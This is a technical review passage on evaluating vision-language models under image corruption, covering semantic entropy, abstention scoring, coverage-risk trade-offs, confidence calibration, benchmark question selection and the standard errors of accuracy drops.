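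The 22% accuracy may be partly a scoring artefact. In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), Ferdous tested the same model with the same low-light settings, again on 100 food photographs, and measured 60% accuracy. That study's scoring program accepted replies that ignored the requested answer format, such as "Beignets". If the earlier program rejected such replies, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was smaller than it looked. The prompts may also have differed, which could explain some of the difference.

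The follow-up also tested whether a confidence threshold set to let each model answer 90% of the clean images still works on corrupted ones. In severe low light, a 7-billion-parameter model answered only 39% of the images and made no mistakes. With strong glare, a compressed 2-billion-parameter model answered 65% of the images and gave wrong answers on 12% of all the images.

Another weakness of token probability for free text is that it mixes uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. A model can put nearly all its probability on answers that mean the same thing, such as "bus", "city bus" and "coach", and still give each phrase a low probability.

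### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes most differences in wording by grouping answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method for language models:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling turned on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to an entailment model (a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another).
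3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The simplest version uses each group's share of the answers, q_j:

SE = −(sum of q_j × log q_j)

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times per photograph what is parked at the kerb. On the clean photograph, the model answers "A bus" five times, "City bus" three times, "It's a bus" once and "A truck" once. If the entailment model groups all the bus answers together, the shares are 90% and 10%, and SE is 0.33. On the blurred photograph, five answers mean "bus", three "truck" and two "van", so SE is 1.03. The most common answer is still "bus", but SE has roughly tripled. Without grouping, the clean answers would have an entropy of 1.17, and the model would seem less certain about the clean image than the blurred one.

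Semantic entropy doesn't use a reference answer, so a model that says "truck" every time scores 0, the best possible value, even if that is wrong. A tester could calculate something like RAS by using the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence and having a judge decide whether that group is correct. Normalising the entropy would also need a new rule, since an open question has no fixed number of options. With ten samples, dividing by log 10 would work, because there can be at most ten groups.

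Sampling also works for multiple choice when a company doesn't release option scores. Sui and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-Plus and got a RAS of −0.036 from sampled answers and −0.037 from the option scores. The test covered only 100 questions and one type of corruption, and both values are close to 0, so the two methods might not agree as well on larger shifts.

### The cost of sampling and the choice of grouping model

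Sampling ten answers for each of Bench-C's 80,655 corrupted images would produce about 807,000 answers per model. Comparing every pair of an image's answers in both directions could take up to 90 entailment checks per image, or about 7.3 million in total.

Ten samples may also be too few. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared estimates from small samples with estimates from 100 answers to text questions. The standard formula gave small-sample estimates that were too low on average, because some meanings never appeared in the small sample. Their correction for unseen meanings reduced the error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

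This bias could hide part of the effect of corruption. By a standard approximation, the measured entropy is too low by (M − 1) / 2N, where M is the number of possible meanings and N is the number of samples. With ten samples, that is 0.05 for two meanings and 0.25 for six, so if blur raises the number of possible meanings from two to six, the measured rise in entropy is about 0.2 too small.

The choice of grouping model matters too. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested several models on pairs of answers. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as a three-word reply and a full sentence that both name Paris. A general sentence encoder made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact.

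In a corruption test, a mistake by the entailment model could look like a loss of confidence. If blur makes some answers longer, the entailment model may put them in separate groups, which raises entropy even though every answer still means "bus". The encoder could instead group answers that say "bus" with answers that say "truck", which would hide a real loss of confidence.

Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The encoder improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 comparisons, some of which used models that take images. It processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair, so the computation grows much more slowly with the number of samples.

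### Semantic entropy on corrupted images

No published study appears to have used semantic entropy to compare how robust models are across types and severities of image corruption. In the closest work, *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make ten slightly noisy copies of an image, sample one answer for each, group the answers by meaning and measure how far apart the groups are. They use the result to predict whether the model's answer to the original image is wrong.

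Plain semantic entropy stayed low for some wrong answers to misleading images because the model repeated the same mistake in every sample. Adding noise raised the entropy by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 in four model-dataset combinations, and three of the increases were statistically significant. On A-OKVQA, sampling from noisy copies raised semantic entropy's AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.70 to 0.76, and the full method reached 0.78.

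These results suggest that entropy can respond to image noise even when repeated sampling from the clean image shows no uncertainty. But Huy and colleagues used a single, mild noise level, so their study doesn't measure how uncertainty grows with severity. *VL-Uncertainty* (2024) blurs the image at several strengths but also rephrases the question, so it is hard to attribute a change in the answers to the blur. Huy and colleagues found that rephrasing affected the answers more than noise did.

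A rise in entropy on a badly corrupted image may also be the right response. If blur leaves only a large dark box, it is reasonable for a model's answers to vary between "bus", "truck" and "van" rather than be "truck" all ten times. A tester therefore needs to check, at each severity, whether answers with high entropy are wrong more often than those with low entropy.

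## Scoring refusals and stated uncertainty on badly degraded images

Because reference answers normally describe the clean image, a model that guesses "bus" from a dark blur can outscore one that truthfully says the image is too blurry to tell. Stronger corruption makes more questions unanswerable, so the accuracy drop at high severity partly measures how readily a model guesses.

R-Bench defines high strength as damage severe enough to mislead people, so it should have many such questions, but people scored about the same at every strength. Averaged over the three answer formats, they scored 0.671 at low strength, 0.670 at middle and 0.672 at high, while GPT-4o fell from 0.644 to 0.604. The strongest corruptions may be milder than the definition implies, or the high-strength images may have come with easier questions. People's scores varied more with the kind of damage, from 0.602 for camera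 problems such as a fogged or shaking lens to 0.713 for transmission errors such as lost blocks. A strength label is a poor guide to whether a question can still be answered, so testers have to check individual images.

### Deciding which questions can still be answered

The most direct way to check whether a question can be answered from a corrupted image is to show the image to several people who have never seen the clean one, ask the question, and accept "can't tell" as an answer. The tester might call the question answerable if at least three of five people give the reference answer. Some of them may be guessing, so another group should answer the same question without an image. If the reference answer is as common in that group, the corrupted image probably adds nothing.

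People's answers don't set a firm limit on what a model can read. For example, dividing every pixel value by 15 makes an 8-bit photograph look black, but it still has about 17 brightness levels. A model could use these to recover shapes that a person misses on a normal screen.

The other approach is to remove the evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) turned answerable questions into unanswerable ones by masking or blurring the relevant part of an image, hiding document pages, or rewriting the question. Two multimodal models then tried each altered question. If both could answer it, the team altered it again or dropped it. Three people checked a sample and confirmed 98% of the questions labelled unanswerable. The human check matters because the checking models came from the same family as the tested ones, and a shared weakness could make an answerable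 question look unanswerable.

### One test, several scores

Suppose two models answer questions about 100 corrupted images. Model C answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model D answers 60, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Scoring rule | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions count as wrong | 60% | 50% |
| Abstentions left out | 60% | 83% |
| One point gained per right answer, one lost per error | 20 points | 40 points |

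C wins under the first rule and D under the other two. Leaving abstentions out also lets a model score 100% by answering only the easiest question.

Answerability labels add information that none of these rules uses. Suppose that 70 of the images still show enough to answer the question and 30 don't, and that the answers divide like this:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 55 | 49 |
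| Answerable: wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Answerable: declined | 0 | 15 |
| Unanswerable: matches the reference by luck | 5 | 1 |
| Unanswerable: wrong | 25 | 4 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 0 | 25 |

C is right on 79% of the answerable questions and D on 70%, so C is better at either reading damaged images or guessing. But D declines 83% of the unanswerable questions, while C declines none. If declining is the right response to an unanswerable question, D responds correctly to 74 of the 100 images and C to 55. Five of C's 60 points under the first rule came from correct guesses on unanswerable questions.

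### Coverage, risk and effective reliability

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, adapted two measures from earlier work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Risk is the average error on those answers:

coverage = answered / all questions

risk = sum of (1 − Acc) over answered questions / number answered

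Acc is the score of an answer, from 0 to 1. C has 100% coverage and 40% risk, and D has 60% coverage and 17% risk. If abstentions count as wrong, accuracy is coverage times the average score of the answers given, which for D is 60% × 83% = 50%.

Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk, because the system drops its least confident answers first. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. A tester can summarise the curve by the area under it, or by the largest coverage at a fixed risk, such as 1%.

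Whitehead and colleagues found that models had to decline most questions to keep risk low, even on undamaged images. The best models were over 70% accurate on VQA v2, but when their own answer probabilities were used as confidence scores, they could answer less than 7.5% of the questions at 1% risk. For one model, training a separate component to predict whether an answer was correct raised this share from 6.8% to 15.6%.

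To combine coverage and risk in one number, they defined effective reliability, which charges a cost c for each wrong answer:

Φ_c = Acc if the model answers and Acc is above 0; −c if it answers and Acc is 0; 0 if it abstains

The final score is the average over all questions. With c = 1, C scores 0.20 and D scores 0.40, the same comparison as in the table. The two models tie at c = 1/3, so D is better whenever the penalty for an error is more than a third of the credit for a right answer. Above c = 5, D scores less than a model that declines everything, which always scores 0. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), which uses this metric on photographs of food and on VizWiz, notes that risk is undefined for a model that declines everything.

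Figures from *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) illustrate the trade-off on 300 questions about videos. The last three columns are calculated from the coverage and risk.

| Coverage | Risk | Φ with c = 1 | Φ with c = 10 | Φ with c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 23.6% | 0.52 | −1.58 | −22.6 |
| 63.7% | 9.4% | 0.52 | −0.02 | −5.4 |
| 17.3% | 1.9% | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.16 |

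With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering nearly everything is as good as answering two thirds. With a penalty of 10, the strictest of the three thresholds is best, and with a penalty of 100 it would be better to answer nothing. The 1.9% risk comes from one wrong answer out of 52, so the true risk could plausibly be as high as 10%.

Effective reliability subtracts the penalty c only when an answer scores exactly 0, which suits VQA's human-agreement score. If a judge of free-text answers gives the wrong answer "a truck" 0.2 for being relevant, that answer adds slightly to the total, whatever the value of c. The tester therefore has to choose a score below which a free-text answer counts as an error.

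In a corruption test, coverage and risk are most useful when reported separately for each severity. Suppose a model answers 95% of clean images and 40% of badly corrupted ones, with a risk of 10% in both cases. If refusals count as wrong, its accuracy falls from about 86% to 36%. Another model answers everything and falls from 86% to 50%. Its accuracy drops less, but half of its answers about corrupted images are wrong.

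The tester should set the confidence threshold on clean images and use the same one on corrupted images. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) points out that a threshold chosen for one level of risk does not carry over to a different kind of data. Choosing a new threshold for each severity would hide this problem.

### Tests that degrade the image

Few abstention benchmarks degrade the image itself. One that does is KIE-HVQA, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built from identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. Its 400 test items ask for a piece of text, such as an ID number, after the team blurred or covered some of the characters. The scoring depends on the state of each character:

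- The model should copy a clearly legible character.
- It should also give a character that is damaged but that a person could still recognise.
- It should leave a space for a character that nobody could recognise.

In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and a completely hidden "ti", so the strict rule requires the output "Beau ful", even though anyone who knows English could correctly fill in the missing letters. The rule makes more sense for a dosage or an ID number, where the surrounding characters don't determine the missing one. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, similarly argues that in text recognition generally, a model's knowledge of language raises its scores on clean modern pages but can become a liability when the text is badly degraded.

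He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on this task, and it beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points in what they call hallucination-free accuracy. Some of that gap may come from training on the benchmark's convention, since they rewarded the model for leaving a space in its 2,000 training samples. Their accuracy measure for degraded characters mixes reading damaged characters with declining to guess hidden ones, so a model could get the same score by being good at either. Multimodal models helped label which characters were still visible, so some labels may reflect what those models could read.

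Some of the 942 unanswerable questions in MM-AQA, a benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues, have degraded images. In the part based on MMMU's exam questions, 60 of the 253 unanswerable questions have an image that the team blurred, darkened or covered with black bars. Another 80 have an image with large areas masked or cropped. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer when the prompt strongly warned it against wrong answers and told it to reason step by step.

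| What the team changed | Questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, darkness or bars over the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| Part of the image masked or cropped away | 80 | 26.2% |
| Question rewritten to ask for something the image can't show | 65 | 78.5% |
| Question made ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |

The model declined far more often when the question was flawed than when the image was. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that a coherent question and a partly visible image lead a model to answer, whereas a dark or uniformly blurred image is obviously damaged. With 60 questions, the 43.3% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

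These images are also much more degraded than those in most corruption tests. MM-AQA's blur has a radius of 18 pixels and covers about 85% of the image, and the team also masked labels. The strongest Gaussian blur in VLM-RobustBench has a radius of 2.5 pixels. Many questions probably become unanswerable somewhere between these two levels, which is where testers most need to know whether models decline at the right point.

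### Unanswerable questions about clean images

Most abstention research uses undamaged images and questions that can't be answered from them. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three open models 900 such questions about 176 images. Some questions need context from outside the picture, some assume something false, some are too vague, and about a third ask for subjective or philosophical judgements. Without special instructions, the models declined 13.9%, 26.6% and 34.7% of the questions. A model that declines a philosophical question may still guess at a blurred street sign, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave on corrupted images.

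*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) is closer to a corruption test because people decided, for each item, whether the evidence was sufficient. Each question comes with a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. The benchmark replaces one, two or all three with material about something else, and offers "cannot tell" as one of five options. The table shows the abstention rates (%) of people and three of the ten models for the computer-generated videos, without step-by-step reasoning.

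| Sources replaced | People | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | VideoLLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| One | 0.0 | 18.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Two | 1.2 | 43.8 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| All three | 97.6 | 81.4 | 59.6 | 14.9 |
| Abstention calibration error | 0 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

The last row is the average gap between the model's abstention rate and people's over the four levels. Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 have almost the same average gap, but Gemini 2.0 often declines when people could answer, while VideoLLaMA2 rarely declines when they couldn't. A model that never abstained would score about 25, only slightly worse than VideoLLaMA2, so the average should be reported with the full rows.

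The same measure would suit a corruption test if it used severity levels instead of replaced sources and took people's "can't tell" rate as the target at each level. However, Al Nazi and colleagues note that replacing a whole source creates a clear-cut conflict, so their findings may not apply to gradual damage.

### Prompts that permit refusal

A sentence in the prompt can change the refusal rate more than most corruptions change accuracy. Madhusudhan and colleagues compared a standard prompt, which left the models free to abstain without asking them to, with one that described the consequences of a wrong answer. These are the results for the exam questions:

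| Model | Declined unanswerable questions, standard → strict prompt | Accuracy on answerable questions, standard → strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |

GPT-5 declined more unanswerable questions than Claude under the standard prompt but fewer under the strict one. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have some sense of their uncertainty that the standard prompt doesn't bring out. Claude's results support this, since its accuracy on answerable questions fell only slightly under the strict prompt, and a general tendency to refuse would have lowered it more. GPT-5's accuracy on those questions fell further, by 6.5 points.

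Another variant prompted Claude to list what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding. Claude then declined 62.8% of the unanswerable exam questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, the best result of any single-model method on that set.

Even the position of the instruction affects how often models refuse. Suresh and colleagues asked models to refuse if the image didn't hold enough evidence. Moving this instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points for two InternVL3 models and raised them by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These net changes understate the effect, because some questions switched from refusal to answer while others switched from answer to refusal. Moving an instruction changed whether the model answered on 14% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model and the instruction.

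A corruption test should therefore publish its prompt and repeat at least part of the test with a second one. One prompt could ask for a best guess and the other allow "can't tell". The best-guess run measures how much the model can still extract from the image, and the other measures whether it recognises when that is too little to answer. Multiple-choice questions without a "can't tell" option allow only the first measurement.

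### Partly hedged answers

Many answers about damaged images fall between a plain answer and a refusal. Madhusudhan and colleagues detect abstentions by searching for a list of typical phrases. Suresh and colleagues use a model judge, which counts a hedged answer as an attempt and also flags replies that mix a refusal with an answer. The two approaches could treat the same replies about a blurred bus quite differently:

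| Reply | Search for refusal phrases | Judge that counts hedges as attempts |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably a bus" | Answer | Attempt |
| "A vehicle, but I can't tell which kind" | Refusal | Probably an attempt |
| "Too blurry to tell, but perhaps a bus" | Refusal | Probably an attempt, flagged as mixed |
| "Too blurry to tell" | Refusal | Refusal |

Replies that combine a refusal with an attempted answer can be common. After Suresh and colleagues trained their models to refuse more often, up to 33% of a model's replies were mixed in this way. For such a model, the choice between the two approaches could change the refusal rate by tens of percentage points.

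Rather than sorting these replies into two categories, a judge can record three things separately: the single answer the reply gives, if any; whether that answer is correct; and how much confidence the reply expresses. For a photo of a bus, "probably a bus" is then a correct answer given with some doubt. "A bus or a truck" gives no single answer and should get less credit, however the judge handles partial credit elsewhere.

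The hedge should affect the score, or a model could add "probably" to every answer without penalty. One option is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the claimed probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, the tester could read a plain "a bus" as 100% and "probably a bus" as 70%.

| Share of answers that are right | Average penalty, plain answers | Average penalty, "probably" every time |
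|---|---|---|
| 95% (clean images) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 60% (corrupted images) | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Hedging every answer lowers a model's score on clean images and raises it on corrupted ones, which is the right incentive. But the tester chose 70% as the meaning of a vague word, and a different choice would change the scores.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids vague wording, but the number may not be useful. Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL-2B for its confidence on photographs of food with six kinds of damage at three severities. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, including the clean one. In severe low light, the average was 87% but measured accuracy was 22%, though part of that gap may be a scoring artefact. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable number in only one of five trial attempts.

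Ferdous rescaled stated confidence using a correction fitted on clean images. This brought the calibration error close to zero under mild damage, but in severe low light the error grew from 0.65 to 0.76. If stated confidence barely changes with the image, no fixed rescaling can make it track accuracy.

Larger models have the same weakness. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three commercial models on corrupted images. It found that their confidence estimates got worse as the corruption became more severe, and that the models were overconfident in most experiments. According to Ferdous's summary, it also found that models that refused more often were better calibrated.

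Part of that improvement can arise simply because the calculation excludes refused questions. Suppose models C and D both state 87% confidence on every answer. C is right 60% of the time, so it overstates its accuracy by 27 points. D is right on 83% of the questions it answers, so it overstates its accuracy by only 4 points. D's stated confidence is no more informative than C's, and D looks well calibrated only because it declined the questions it would probably have got wrong. Calibration results on corrupted images therefore need to include coverage.

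A threshold on stated confidence can also determine when a model abstains, but the best threshold varies between question sets. Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated low ratings as abstentions. On the document questions, the best rule accepted only ratings of 5. It caught 76.6% of the unanswerable questions overall and 96.4% of those with a blurred figure. On the exam questions, the best rule rejected only ratings of 1 and caught 14 of 253. The researchers chose both thresholds on the test questions, so even these results are optimistic.

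### When a score rewards too much refusal

A benchmark made up largely of unanswerable questions favours models that refuse often. About 45% of the questions in MM-AQA are unanswerable. Madhusudhan and colleagues also tested a setup in which a second copy of a model checked the first copy's answer and could replace it with "I don't know". On the exam questions with the strict prompt, this raised Claude's correct refusals from 41.7% to 90.1% but cut its accuracy on answerable questions from 59.7% to 36.3%.

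Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many images are really unreadable. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the share of correct responses is:

(1 − u) × accuracy on answerable questions + u × correct refusals on unanswerable ones

The pair beats the single model only if u is above about 33%. In a corruption test with mostly mild damage, u is probably far lower, and the extra refusals would do more harm than good. A tester can estimate u at each severity from the human answerability check.

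Overall accuracy can hide the damage that extra refusals do. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, added several abstention methods to the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model and counted the right answers each one lost on 5,626 answerable questions about clean images. One method lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points because it lost 62 right answers but gained 41 others. Another, which used a small classifier to predict whether a question was answerable, recognised 92% of the unanswerable questions but lost 298 right answers. When Zhang set the classifier's threshold to lose at most 0.5% of answers on separate calibration data, it recognised 74% of the unanswerable questions and lost 8 right answers.

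To score refusals on corrupted images, the tester runs the model once with a prompt that asks for a best guess and once with a prompt that allows refusal, then counts the answerable images where a right answer became a refusal. Clean images need the same count, because if a model declines to answer on 15% of clear photographs, corruption didn't cause those refusals.

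## Which questions and corruptions are averaged, and how large the noise is

A model's robustness score is an average over questions, types of corruption and severities. A tester can change this average without changing the model, for example by adding easy questions, leaving out a harsh corruption or stopping at a mild severity. The average comes from a limited sample of questions, so chance accounts for part of any drop.

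### How Bench-C chose its questions

Corruption rarely changes models' answers to some questions, so those questions can't separate robust models from fragile ones. Sui and colleagues give a question about colour as an example, and they filtered out such questions to build Bench-C.

They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and gave them to three small models (MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) under 19 corruptions at five severities. For each model and corruption, they measured how much the five answers varied:

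G = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of π_k²)

K is the number of options and π_k is the share of the five answers that chose option k. Suppose the options are bus, truck, tram and van, and a model answers "bus" at the three mildest severities and "truck" at the two strongest. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so G = 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64. If the model gives the same answer at all five severities, G is 0, whether that answer is right or wrong.

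Each question's score, κ, is G averaged over the corruptions and the three models. Sui and colleagues dropped every question on which at least one of the three models never varied its answer, leaving 1,750. They then gave each question a diversity score, ν, which is lower the more its image and text resemble those of questions already chosen. They kept the 849 questions whose κ + ν was above average.

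G leaves out the answer to the clean image. If a model answers "bus" on the clean photograph and "truck" at all five severities, G is 0, even though corruption made the answer wrong every time. The selection therefore favours questions where the answer changes between severities over questions where the mildest corruption causes a mistake that persists at higher severities.

### What the selection gains and costs

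The selection cuts the number of answers to corrupted images from 380,000 to about 81,000 per model and makes the drops larger and easier to compare. The 13 tested models lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points on average. Sui and colleagues don't appear to report these models' drops on all 4,000 questions, so it isn't clear how much the selection widened the gaps.

Bench-C's average drop of 7.2 points covers only the questions it kept, so it doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. If the 3,151 rejected questions had no drop, the average over the full pool would be about 1.5 points. The true average probably lies between the two.

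Bench-C also has a larger share of questions about web pages, maps and charts than the original pool, and a smaller share about driving and coarse perception. It would therefore be less relevant to someone choosing a model for a car.

The result also depends on the three selector models. Sui and colleagues removed each model in turn and counted how many of the 849 questions remained, first keeping the pool of 1,750 fixed and then rebuilding it from the other two models.

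| Selector removed | Questions kept, fixed pool | Questions kept, rebuilt pool |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 726 (86%) | 690 (81%) |
| MoonDream2 | 705 (83%) | 641 (76%) |
| Ovis2-1B | 727 (86%) | 674 (79%) |

Choosing 849 of the 1,750 at random would keep about 49%, so the overlap is well above chance. But removing one small model can replace about a quarter of the benchmark.

Sui and colleagues also calculated the variation in answers for the 13 tested models and found it similarly high on the 849 chosen questions. This suggests that the selection works for larger models too. However, they checked only these questions, so they could not have found rejected ones that small models answered consistently but larger models would not have.

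### The mix of corruptions

Most benchmarks give every corruption equal weight, so the choice of corruptions determines what the average measures. Of the 133 settings in VLM-RobustBench, 30 change colour or tone and only 3 are JPEG compression, although compression is far more common in practice than a 90-degree shift in hue.

Saxena and colleagues weight corruptions differently in two of their averages. Their average RCE (the drop divided by visual gain) weights every setting equally, which gives the seven on/off transformations, such as flips, 5% of the weight. Their mean corruption error weights every corruption type equally, which gives those seven 14%. On MMBench, the average RCE is 5.4%, and would be 6.0% if every type were weighted equally.

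The choice of corruptions can also reverse a comparison between models. The table shows drops on MMBench at high severity, in percentage points.

| Corruption | Gemma 3 (12B) | Molmo2 (average of two models) |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 23.4 | 24.7 |
| Glass blur | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Zoom blur | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Pixelation | 11.4 | 8.3 |
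| Solarisation (inverting the bright pixels) | 10.1 | 8.5 |

Gemma would be slightly ahead on a benchmark with only upsampling, elastic distortion and glass blur, with an average loss of about 20 points compared with 21 for Molmo2. If the benchmark had only the other four corruptions, Molmo2 would be well ahead, with an average loss of 8 points compared with 12 for Gemma. Gemma's small lead could be chance, but Molmo2's advantage on shot noise is too large for that.

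*Response Wide Shut?* argues that models already handle many common corruptions well, so it tests seven that affect them more, four of which are kinds of noise. Even so, the change in accuracy of the models' written answers ranges from a gain of 0.2 points for BLIP-2 to a loss of 6.8 points for LLaVA-NeXT.

A tester who knows where a model will be used can weight the corruptions by how often they occur there. For the InternVL3.5 models, the drop averages 13.7 points over nine corruptions that Saxena and colleagues list at high severity. If half of a camera's corrupted images have motion blur (a 7.3-point drop) and half have heavy compression (0.6), the expected drop on those images is 4.0 points.

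### Severity and difficulty

Mild glass blur reduced models' accuracy on MMBench far more than strong darkening did, so severity is a poor guide to difficulty across different corruptions. But the average drop over all 42 graded corruptions grows with severity, from 0.7 points at low severity to 1.9 at medium and 4.6 at high. A benchmark that reports only high severity would therefore show about six times the loss of one that reports only low severity.

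Saxena and colleagues also counted how often a model's accuracy dropped less at one severity than at the one below it. This happened at least once in 30% of model-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that sampling variance can't explain these reversals because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds rule out variation in the noise pattern, but a different sample of questions could still change the order. If three severities did equal harm, chance alone would break the expected order up to five times in six. Many corruptions barely affect accuracy on MMMU-Pro, where one question is worth about 0.3 points, so a single answer can cause a reversal.

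Glass blur is a more convincing exception, because the drop it caused shrank from low to high severity in all four model families, not just in Qwen3-VL. For Gemma, it went from 10.7 points to 5.5. The settings may explain this. Glass blur normally swaps neighbouring pixels and then blurs the result, but Saxena and colleagues list only the strength of the blur as a parameter. If the amount of swapping stayed the same, a stronger blur would have smoothed over more of the scrambled pixels.

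Sui and colleagues track each question across all five severity levels instead of comparing averages. They separate temporary losses, where a wrong answer becomes right again at a higher severity, from lasting ones. A temporary loss is more likely to reflect an unstable answer than missing visual information.

### The sampling error of a drop

Because the model answers the same questions twice, the uncertainty of a drop depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. Let b be the number of right-wrong pairs, c the number of wrong-right pairs and n the number of questions. The drop is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is:

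SE = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Each question contributes 1 to the drop if the answer became wrong, −1 if it became right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the drop is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of n, the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the drop.

Model A had 20 right-wrong and 2 wrong-right pairs on 100 questions, so its drop of 18 points has a standard error of 4.3. Model B had 8 and 4, so its drop of 4 points has a standard error of 3.4. B's interval runs from about −3 to 11 points, so we can't conclude from these 100 questions that corruption hurt B. The results do suggest that A lost more than B, since the two drops differ by 14 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 if the models' errors are unrelated.

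Clean and corrupted accuracy aren't enough to calculate this error. The hypothetical model with the same two accuracies as A, but 38 changed answers instead of 22, has a standard error of 5.9 points. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would give 5.4 for A and, for B, 7.0, which is twice the correct value.

Saxena and colleagues report how often answers changed in each direction, so the formula can be applied to their results. The table shows the typical standard error for one model and one corruption. The last column uses 324 questions instead of the stated 532 because the published MMMU-Pro accuracies seem to imply 324.

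| Severity | MMBench drop | SE, 869 questions | MMMU-Pro drop | SE, 532 questions | SE, 324 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Middle | 1.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| High | 4.55 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

Saxena and colleagues call a corruption benign if it lowers the score by at most 1 point. On MMBench, the true effect behind a measured drop of 0.8 points at low severity could be anything from a small gain to a loss of almost 2 points. On MMMU-Pro with 324 questions, a harmless corruption would fail to be labeled benign about one time in six. An interval of plus or minus 1 point would take about 1,100 questions if answers changed as often as they do on MMBench at low severity, and about 3,000 if they changed as often as at high severity. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of the 4,329 questions in the full MMBench development set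 to save computation.

The drop for every corruption is measured from the same clean score, so averaging over many corruptions doesn't remove the error in that score. Gemma had the lowest share of benign low-severity corruptions on MMMU-Pro (28.6%), but a few lucky answers on the clean images could have made all of its drops larger.

Worst-case drop tends to overstate the harm from corruption because it is the largest of many noisy values. If 133 harmless settings had independent errors of 1.1 points, the largest measured drop would be nearly 3 points.

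For one corruption setting on Bench-C's 849 selected questions, the typical standard error is about 1.4 points, larger than on MMBench because the selected questions change more often. The average drop is about five times that error. If none of the rejected questions ever changed, the drop and its error on all 4,000 questions would both be about a fifth as large, so the drop would stand out from the noise equally well. The selection makes differences look larger in points, but its main statistical benefit is reaching the same certainty with far fewer answers.

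This formula doesn't apply to comparisons between corruption strengths in R-Bench, because the low-strength and high-strength images seem to come with different questions. For a model that gets 74% of about 165 multiple-choice questions right at each strength, the difference between strengths has a standard error of 4.8 points. The 20 models' average fall of 6 points could therefore partly reflect harder questions at high strength.

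### Models that score higher on degraded images

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) report that some models score higher on degraded images. They applied Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to several question sets. The table shows the change in score, in points, averaged over the five corruptions.

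| Model | MathVista (mathematics) | ScienceQA, questions with images | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | +1.08 | −0.29 | −3.11 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | +1.52 | +0.35 | −7.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | −4.58 | −3.23 | −14.02 |

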